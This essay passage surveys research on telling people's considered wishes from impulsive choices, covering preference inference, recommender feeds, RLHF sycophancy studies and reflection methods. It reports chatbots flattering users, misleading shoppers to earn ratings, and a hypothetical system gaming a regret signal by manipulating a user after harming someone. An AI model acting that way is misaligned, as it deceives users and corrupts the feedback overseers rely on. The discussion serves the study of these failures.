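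Evidence about how a person reasons can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has an even better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Yudkowsky's AI uses this kind of evidence when it finds the hatred behind Fred's decision to kill Steve. An observer would still need to work out what the parts of a brain represent.

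Researchers have made more progress on the easier problem of inferring what a rational person wants. Even a perfectly rational person's choices fit many reward functions, but Rawat and Rust describe several kinds of data that narrow them down. An observer who watches the same person in two environments that work differently enough can identify the rewards up to a constant. Observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both their rewards and how much they discount the future. If the observer already knows the reward, as with tennis players who want to win the game, the players' choices can reveal what they believe about their own serves. Some predictions about behaviour under new conditions also hold whichever of the fitting rewards is correct. But these results assume that people pursue their rewards competently, and an angry man may not.

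*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to economists' attempts to correct preferences. A ranking of outcomes can reflect values, addiction, social pressure or an impulse purchase, and nothing in the ranking shows which. Economists have proposed excluding choices made under distorting conditions, or asking what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must still decide which conditions distort choices and what information is enough, and that a theory of preferences can't answer either question. They prefer to state in advance what kind of thing can count as a value. That is also a normative assumption, but designers and users can see it and argue about it.

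### Doughnuts, detours and present bias

Two years before the theorem, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) showed how much a well-chosen assumption can achieve. The paper addresses a weakness of the softmax rule, which treats all mistakes as random. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake every time. A system using the softmax rule could predict his next cigarette perfectly, but it would conclude that he wants to smoke and so be wrong about what he values.

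"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" addresses this problem by building particular mistakes into its model. An imaginary person walks around a small grid of streets looking for lunch and discounts later rewards along a hyperbolic curve like Ainslie's. The program considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how impatient they are, how randomly they choose, and whether they foresee their own impatience. It calculates how probable the observed walk would be for each one, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which kinds of people are most likely.

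Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth foresees that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café. Her detour suggests that she wants to avoid temptation, since she would otherwise have little reason to take the longer route. If the insulted man crosses the road to avoid a bar where people provoke him, he may also be trying to avoid temptation, although he may be afraid of getting hurt as well.

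In one test, the program was given three walks by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not allow for present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% said the person preferred the café. That is close to the program's estimate but also to an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason the same way.

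In two other experiments, people's explanations depended on what they knew about the walker. In one, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café on other days rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes. In the other, people who saw a single walk and knew nothing about the walker more often suggested a mistaken belief or a simple preference. Some thought the person who took the long route had been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

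The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it considers only a small family of planners. It also assumes that a person's real preferences are the ones without the discounting, so impatience counts as a mistake. Most people would accept this about lunch. The assumption wouldn't be enough for the insulted man, because anger also raises the value he puts on revenge, and someone would have to decide whether to treat that as a mistake too.

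Later researchers have mostly extended this approach by allowing more kinds of error or working out what a given kind of error leaves uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt to learn the planner itself by starting with a noisily rational one and adjusting it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines present bias, using the example of an agent that would like to buy a gym membership and then exercise. It points out that only exponential discounting never produces preference reversals, and that there are several ways to define planning with any other kind. Observers who choose different definitions can therefore interpret the same unused membership differently.

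In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a person was trying to do from a few demonstrations. It models the person as a planner with limited ability to choose the steps of a task and make the movements. This model suits someone who pursues one goal imperfectly, but not someone who wants two incompatible things.

### Two selves and one feed

Recommendation systems routinely have to infer what users want from choices that may be impulsive. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social media company to the host of a party. The host sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, assumes the guest loves them, and refills the bowl. But the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a company that wants only to make its users happy can fail if it judges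 their happiness by what they do.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post or video, there is a probability p that it hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. There is also a probability q, after each item, that the considered self is still interested. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing to it. Every item also uses up time worth W elsewhere. The user's expected session, and its expected value to the considered self, are:

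length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the considered self is interested. The second covers the time when it wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps going. The considered self can foresee this, so the user doesn't visit if the value would be negative.

The table works through the formulas with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value to the considered self |
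|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

The company can't tell the second row from the third, because visits grow from five items to six in both. Yet the user is better off than before in one and much worse off in the other. If the company keeps making its content more tempting because visits keep getting longer, it ends up at the fourth row, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only temptation changes. If the company then makes the content more tempting again, the user quits. This may be why people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

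Companies should not remove everything that appeals to impulse, because tempting content is often enjoyable on reflection too. In the model, some temptation makes the user better off when p and v rise together. The urge to pull a child back from the kerb is a more serious example of an impulse that a person would endorse on reflection.

In this model, the considered self decides whether to visit, and the impulsive self partly determines how long the visit lasts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) similarly describes a rational self that decides whether to engage and an impulsive self that determines for how long. If people worked this way, a company could learn a good deal about their considered desires by counting visits instead of minutes, but many people open apps on impulse too.

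Neither model can show that the considered self is the real one. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's actual preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption is unavoidable. The assumption is sensible for crisps and videos, but it would have been a poor one for Huckleberry Finn, whose considered self wanted to turn Jim in.

### What young adults say they want in a news feed

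The models show that behaviour could mislead a recommendation system, but evidence is needed to tell whether it does. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn how people react more than what they think on reflection. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia looked for this kind of gap among American social media users aged 18 to 24.

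Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts were low-quality ones from unreliable, conspiracy-minded or extremely partisan sources. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but didn't engage with them significantly more.

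In interviews, 20 participants built a feed for an imaginary young person from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random selections did. Four of the 20 nevertheless produced something like an engagement-driven feed. Two did so deliberately, thinking as a company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust.

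The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded four people who didn't have one. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. People passed if they engaged with a type of low-quality post to which they had given at most one coin. But splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each only 1.25, so giving one coin hardly amounts to rejection. In the interviews, participants chose posts for an imaginary person, which shows what they think someone ought to read, but they may hold themselves to a lower standard.

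Even so, the same people, looking at the same types of content within a few minutes, favoured quality when they divided a budget of coins but showed no clear preference for it in their reactions as they scrolled. One participant had once liked a conspiracy post and then received many similar ones. A man who spends an evening reading about people who humiliated their enemies could also receive many more such stories, whether he was enjoying himself or trying to understand why he was so angry.

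### Can a recommender detect a second-order desire?

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that present-day recommendation systems can't tell such cases apart. He imagines skipping one video and watching another for twelve seconds, and gives six explanations for which the system would record the same twelve seconds. He may like videos of this kind and want more. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two, or thinks it a waste of time and would rather have seen the other one, or thinks both are a waste of time. He may have hated it and watched anyway. Or he may not have watched it at all, because his spouse was talking to him.

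Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that a person's actions are not enough to show what he prefers. Brown illustrates this with a smoker. Nobody can tell by watching him light a cigarette whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. The difference lies in a second-order desire, and Brown thinks recommendation systems work against such desires by design. He quotes a simplified ranking formula that gives a post 1 point for a probable like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share. If the insulted man shares a vicious post about the stranger and regrets it a minute later, the share still counts ten times as much as a like.

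This is convincing about clicks and viewing time, but Brown goes too far when he says that second-order preferences can't be inferred from behavioural data. He cites an experiment in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to and kept them until the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Setting a limit is behaviour, and it is fairly good evidence that someone wants to want their phone less. Beth's detour is similar evidence. A system could look for people who mute a topic, or who delete an app and reinstall it a week later. It would still be assuming that a person's decision to set a limit should count for more than their later decision to break it.

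Brown's remedies rely mostly on what people say. He suggests surveys, a choice between competing ranking services, and recommenders that people can talk to. He concedes that many users ignore the controls they already have, but notes that nobody has shown they would ignore better ones.

Brown also sees a drawback in giving people exactly what they ask for. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify kept suggesting a playlist labelled "sapphic". She would probably never have requested them. Like the emigrant whose sister noticed that he wanted to go home, she learned of a desire from something outside herself and then accepted it as her own. Brown's compromise is for the system to tell people about the pattern it has found and ask whether they want more of the same. House would have said yes, while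 a man whose feed had filled with revenge stories could say no.

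## Training on approval in the moment and on considered judgment

Developers of language models collect users' preferences on a very large scale, but mostly in the seconds after the model answers. They first train a model to predict text and imitate examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's ratings to predict which responses they will prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

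Suppose the insulted man describes the stranger to a chatbot that evening, and it answers that the stranger deserves whatever is coming to him. The man gives this a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on that rating, the model becomes very slightly more likely to give such answers to any user. The man might have given a thumbs-down the next morning, but the developer doesn't ask him again.

### The GPT-4o update

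OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed with users or flattered them too much. OpenAI reported that the model was also validating users' doubts, "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions".

One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while others involved memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

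The tests before the release had the same weakness as the training, because asking users whether they approve of a model will not reveal that it has learned to win approval. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users.

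OpenAI changed too many things at once to show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the problem. The company still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped alert it to the problem within two days. The case supports giving immediate ratings less weight and checking them against something else more than it supports ignoring them. OpenAI also promised to steer its models explicitly away from sycophancy, and noted that no single default could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

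### Advice about a quarrel

The closest research to the insult case is a set of studies about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was apparently 48 percentage points higher. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

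Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how this agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum, without knowing that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and others got one that didn't.

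The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
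| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, willingness to repair the conflict fell by about 10%, and willingness to use the chatbot again rose by about 13%. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This measure was exploratory, but it is closer to behaviour than a rating is.

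A warm, human tone made no significant difference to how far the replies changed people's judgments. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made no significant difference either, although they trusted supposed human advisers more. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to apologise. An angry man is presumably not thinking much about the stranger's point of view, and a chatbot that never mentions it doesn't prompt him to.

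Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise, and not only from sycophantic replies making them less willing. According to their 2025 preprint, the live chats concerned fairly minor conflicts, chosen to be ambiguous enough that people might change their minds.

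The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, and didn't follow up to find out whether they had apologised or were glad of what they had done. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict is other people's moral judgment, and it doesn't show what the participant would think after more reflection. The experiments clearly show that sycophancy changes people's intentions and that people like it. The further claim that it moves them away from their volition is plausible mainly because the sycophantic replies left out so much that a person thinking it over would consider.

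Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they thought, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

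Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign of greater mental effort. That is reasonable, but people also write at length when defending themselves, and someone who has to argue for his revenge may become more attached to it. The result for the default chatbot is more useful because it suggests that a system with no special instructions is more like the agreeing condition than the challenging one.

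Chatbots' agreement with users may be fairly easy to reduce. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies endorsing delusions by 73.8%. Users would still have to want that setting, but participants in both experiments preferred the chatbot that took their side.

Some users change their minds about flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who lost motivation and doubted the quality of their work after discovering that ChatGPT had been praising it indiscriminately. Others thought that constant validation had encouraged people to cut off friends or relatives. But some users defended the validation, and a few compared it to established ideas in psychotherapy. One user mentioned an article about a woman going through a divorce who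 found ChatGPT helpful even though it never challenged her. Years later, she might well still endorse that comfort, so a system can't assume that everyone who enjoys agreement would reject it on reflection.

### Approval before and after acting

To find out whether people regret following an AI's advice, researchers need to see what happened afterwards. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study of about 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI assistant, Claude. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. An automated system classified the conversations so that researchers did not have to read people's private exchanges. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in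 a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some severe cases, Claude wrote an entire message to a partner or relative, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. But ratings were below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had already acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgment, such as writing that they should have listened to their own intuition. Ratings stayed high, however, among users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to be acting on it.

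This closely resembles the angry request. The man would rate the chatbot highly while it drafted his threatening message to the stranger, and poorly after he had sent it and seen the result. But the study compared different conversations rather than following the same people from one rating to the next, and it could detect regret only when someone came back and wrote about it. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because a user who has just complained that the advice made him do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The group with false beliefs is more worrying for anyone who hopes to train on later ratings, because these people had acted and were still satisfied.

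### Whether a rating records a preference

These studies assume that a rating at least shows what someone wants at that moment. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on about sixty years of survey research to argue that it often doesn't. In a 1964 study, many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart, apparently because they had no opinion and answered to be polite. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate.

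Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two sets of ratings that researchers use to study alignment. In the first, PRISM, some people had scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to an exchange in which a user says hello and the chatbot says hello back. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's repeated scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had constructed one while answering. They attributed four to mistakes such as careless reading, and only one to a genuine view that was still forming.

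The second set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. More consistent raters also tended to give higher harm scores, by about 13 points out of 100. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

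The researchers selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases do not show that most ratings are empty. The reactor result comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Someone who gives nearly every request a score of 100 will be perfectly consistent and also see a lot of harm, which might explain part of the link between the two. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better model, and that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another.

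One proposed remedy is to ask people the same question twice, in different words or at different times, before treating an answer as a preference. Like a waiting period, this check would catch a request made in anger but miss a grudge held for twenty years. It would treat the man's evening score as unstable, but someone whose answers change can still have a preference, and the check doesn't show which of his two answers to follow.

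People seem to know some things about their future reactions that their past behaviour doesn't reveal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 predictions, and in 551 cases they rated the film at least a day later. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for three stronger systems that the researchers trained. Adding a member's prediction to all the information the systems had reduced the squared error by 26%.

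Members' advantage did not extend to every task. In predicting which of two films a member would like more, members were right 72% of the time and the trained systems 64–67%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. For old films with many ratings, the systems did as well as members or better. Members' earlier predictions about other films were no substitute for a prediction about the film itself, so Chen and colleagues recommend asking about each film. That would take many requests, because members ignored 98.8% of those they were sent.

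This looks inconsistent with the students who expected revenge to improve their mood and with the shoppers who bought food they didn't want later. One difference is that people choosing a film are usually calm when predicting and rating, and have seen hundreds of films before. Few people have much experience of revenge, and they tend to predict its effects while angry. The 551 cases are also unusual because people mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, and they may rate a film partly to match their prediction. To check for this matching, Chen and colleagues used films that members had rated years earlier and then forgotten or misreported as unseen, and still found a correlation of 0.67. So asking people is worthwhile, at least on familiar subjects and in a normal state of mind. For the insulted man, that would mean asking about this stranger and this punishment when he isn't furious, rather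 than relying on a general statement of his values.

### Reflection before a system learns

Several research groups have tried to collect people's considered preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that talks with someone about examples and then uses the conversation to judge new cases on that person's behalf. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples and sometimes collect rubbish in a small orchard it shared with other agents, and had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

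The system begins by sorting the agent's possible behaviours into groups and showing one typical example from each. The person says whether it is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own part of the orchard, and suggests others that the person might consider. If this changes the person's mind, they can go through the examples again. Next, the system looks for the case it is least sure about and asks the person to explain that one too. It measures its uncertainty as

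U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

where p₁ is the probability it gives to "respectful" and p₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful". A case that it scores at 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one at 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of only 0.1. The first is far more worth asking about. Once the system has finished asking, a language model reads the whole conversation and classifies new behaviour as the person would.

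Each person then labelled 50 new cases. The system reached a balanced accuracy of 68% on a sample of these, where guessing would score 50%. A version with examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue reached 59%. In a second study, nine people discussed whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident, and the system scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels scored 79% in that study, but it needed five times as many examples.

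The system was wrong about a third of the time, which is too often for it to decide anything serious, but this was a small test using an old language model, GPT-3.5, and the accuracy would probably be higher today. The harder problem is that several participants changed their definition of respect after seeing the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues present this as evidence that reflection works, and it may be, since people often need someone else to point out what they have missed. But the participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the accuracy score measures how well the system learned the definition they ended up with, not whether that definition was closer to what they valued than the one they started with. If the language model had suggested different features, some participants might have settled on a different definition.

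A system could use a dialogue like this to ask the insulted man about several insults and find out what made some worse than others. He might realise that what he minded was the public humiliation, and that he would accept an apology made in front of the same people. But he would have to be willing to talk, and the participants in these studies spent about 15 minutes on the dialogue in a calm setting.

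In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to get people to reflect in a setting where they mostly act on impulse. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. Users can name things they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension looks for chances to ask about other preferences. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest adding video games to the list of things to avoid. It also asks about videos that only partly match a stated preference, and shows users summaries of what they have been watching.

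The extension then changes the feed. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos in a background tab and watches and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. In effect, this sends the algorithm a record of how the user would behave if they always acted on their stated preferences. The extension can also insert matching videos directly and remove unwanted ones before the user sees them.

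In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version in which they had to remember to update their preferences themselves. The Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where one participant forgot that the extension existed. Videos that participants had said they wanted made up 49.3% of the Compass users' feeds and 58.7% of their viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the other group. The Compass users also felt more in control of the feed, but did not report significantly more purposeful scrolling or time well spent.

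The trial was small, most participants were young, and they were paid to use the extension in a few scheduled half-hour sessions. It shows that people will revise their preferences if a system prompts them at the right moment, and hardly ever if it doesn't. It is less certain whether the revised preferences were more considered. Barua and colleagues note that people mostly reacted to whatever was on the screen. Participants asked for more Beatles history or fewer AI-generated videos, and seldom thought about how long they spent watching or whether they were watching compulsively. A man with a feed full of revenge stories could use Compass to get rid of them or to ask for more. The extension would do either, because it treats any stated preference as a reflective one.

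### Asking for values instead of verdicts

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed a different method in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), because they thought that asking people which response they prefer collects their conclusions but not their reasons. Their method begins with a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one for advice about an abortion. A language model asks each participant how the chatbot should respond, and keeps asking questions until it can describe what the participant thinks is important to pay attention to in that situation. It writes this as a short "values card", which the participant can correct.

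Participants then compare cards. They read a story about someone who was guided by one value and later by another, and say whether that person became wiser. Each yes adds an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, called a moral graph, shows which values people consider wiser for a given kind of situation, and a developer could use those values to guide a model. Unlike vote counting, this method can rank a value highest even if few people start with it, provided others recognise it as an improvement on their own.

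The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. On the question about abortion, values from women who had faced the decision themselves often ranked highest, although the process gave those women no extra weight.

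Those percentages are ratings that people gave right after a pleasant and attentive interview, so they are open to the same doubts as a thumbs-up. A language model also wrote the cards and the stories, and a well-told story might make almost any change look like growth. The 2024 work produced the graph but did not train a model on it. Edelman and colleagues' *Full-Stack Alignment* extends the approach to institutions, but it mostly argues for the idea and does little to test it.

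The main advantage of this format in the insulted man's case is that the interviewer would not accept "torture him" as an answer. It would ask what he was paying attention to when he said it, and he might mention being treated with respect, or making sure the stranger doesn't do the same to somebody weaker. He could still care about these things in the morning. The format therefore separates the judgment in his anger from the demand that came with it, much as Watson's remark about resentment suggests someone should. But it does this partly through a definition of what counts as a value, set in advance, and a man whose wish is settled could object that the interviewer refused to write down what he said.

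### Rating advice after its consequences

Another possibility is to ask people for their ratings later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that immediate ratings are unreliable because the rater has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. A shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely implying that a television has a feature the customer needs, because the customer discovers the truth only after giving the rating. In their experiments, training on immediate ratings made chatbots more misleading in this way, so customers' satisfaction rose while the advice became less useful to them.

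Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so the method simulates them. The rater scores the chatbot's advice only after seeing a plausible account of what followed the customer's choice. The researchers tested this with advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Chatbots trained on these hindsight ratings gave more truthful advice and helped people reach their goals more often than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. People who tried both kinds were more satisfied with the hindsight-trained chatbots. The paper includes a mathematical argument that hindsight helps even if the AI under training produces the simulation, because the rater no longer has to rely on expectations that the chatbot has shaped.

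Language models stood in for the customers during training, and the consequences were easy to describe because the television either has the feature or doesn't. A simulation of the aftermath of torture would have to include the stranger's injuries, the reaction of the man's family, a trial, and how he would feel about all of it for years. More importantly, the simulation can correct a mistake like Fred's, but it doesn't change the rater's mood. If the man watched it that evening, he might enjoy the part about the injuries and dismiss the rest. The system would also have to wait for his anger to pass, or ask someone who wasn't angry to predict how he would feel.

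### Why regret can be gamed

Regret can show that an angry request wasn't what the person really wanted, but a system that simply learns from regret can still go wrong. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the problem with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind but contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome specified by the user occurs. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and he can't reach her because he is in a wheelchair. He sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

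The device has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. It is built to make any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely, which is supposed to rule out anything that would upset him enough to press it. When the man starts to reach for the button, a burning beam crushes him. A future in which he is dead meets the requirement as well as one in which he is content, because nobody presses the button in either.

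The essay argues that human values are complicated, so a short description of a wish leaves out most of what matters. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the essay isn't about AI and doesn't claim an AI would be unable to understand what people want. But the button also illustrates a more general problem with training on regret, which is that there are many ways to stop someone from reporting regret without giving them anything they would be glad of.

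A developer could score a system by the rating a user gives it in the evening minus the regret he reports the next day.

| What the system does | Rating in the evening | Regret reported the next day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to hurt the stranger | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has the stranger tortured | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Has the stranger tortured and spends the night persuading the man that it was justified | 9 | 1 | 8 |

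The regret signal works when the system can choose only between the first two rows, because it makes refusal the better option, which the evening rating alone would not have done. When the third possibility is added, the system does best by having the stranger tortured and then managing how the man feels about it. It could get a similar score by hiding what happened to the stranger, or by making it awkward for the man to complain.

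This can happen without the system planning to deceive anybody, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whatever the reason for the score. The behaviour can be as slight as agreeing with the user. In the sycophancy experiments, conversations with an agreeable chatbot left people more convinced that they had been right, and people who are convinced they were right have less to regret. In Anthropic's study, some people acted on false beliefs and still gave high ratings, and a system that learned from regret would also have treated those cases as successes.

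Developers could make the signal harder to game. Someone other than the system could collect the ratings and tell the man exactly what the system had done before asking him about it. Developers could also penalise the system for regret it should have predicted that evening, whether or not the man reported any. This second measure is closer to extrapolation as Yudkowsky described it, because it depends on how the man would have felt if the system had left him alone overnight. But it requires a good model of him, and the data for building one come largely from people who have already been talking to a chatbot.

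## Which reflection counts: circularity, order and manipulation

Even if developers had a perfect model of the insulted man and could run it through any course of reflection, they would still have to choose one. He could reflect for a night or for fifty years, alone or in company, and different courses might leave him with different wishes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who described Harriet's sadistic wish, has explained why this choice is difficult.

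Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose only goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular line of its code. Programmers could make Clippy much cleverer and then check that line to make sure its values hadn't changed. But they could learn what it values just by reading the line, without making it any cleverer. Humans seem to have no such line. Their desires, beliefs, habits and principles form a tangle, which an idealisation procedure is supposed to make coherent. On the view Carlsmith examines, a person's values are whatever the right procedure produces, so nobody can identify that procedure by requiring it to leave the person's values unchanged. Yet some procedures are obviously wrong, since enough blows to the head might make someone want to eat bricks.

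Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure: without reference to the person, by the person's actual attitudes, or by the attitudes the person would have if idealised. He finds serious problems with all three.

### Full information and the cool hour

The most promising standard that ignores the person's attitudes is full information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Facts would help her, as they help Fred with his boxes. But people expect reflection to do more than correct factual mistakes. Carlsmith imagines Ernesto, who is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't face doing it, though he would want himself to if he could think dispassionately. Like the angry man, Ernesto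 may already have all the facts he needs.

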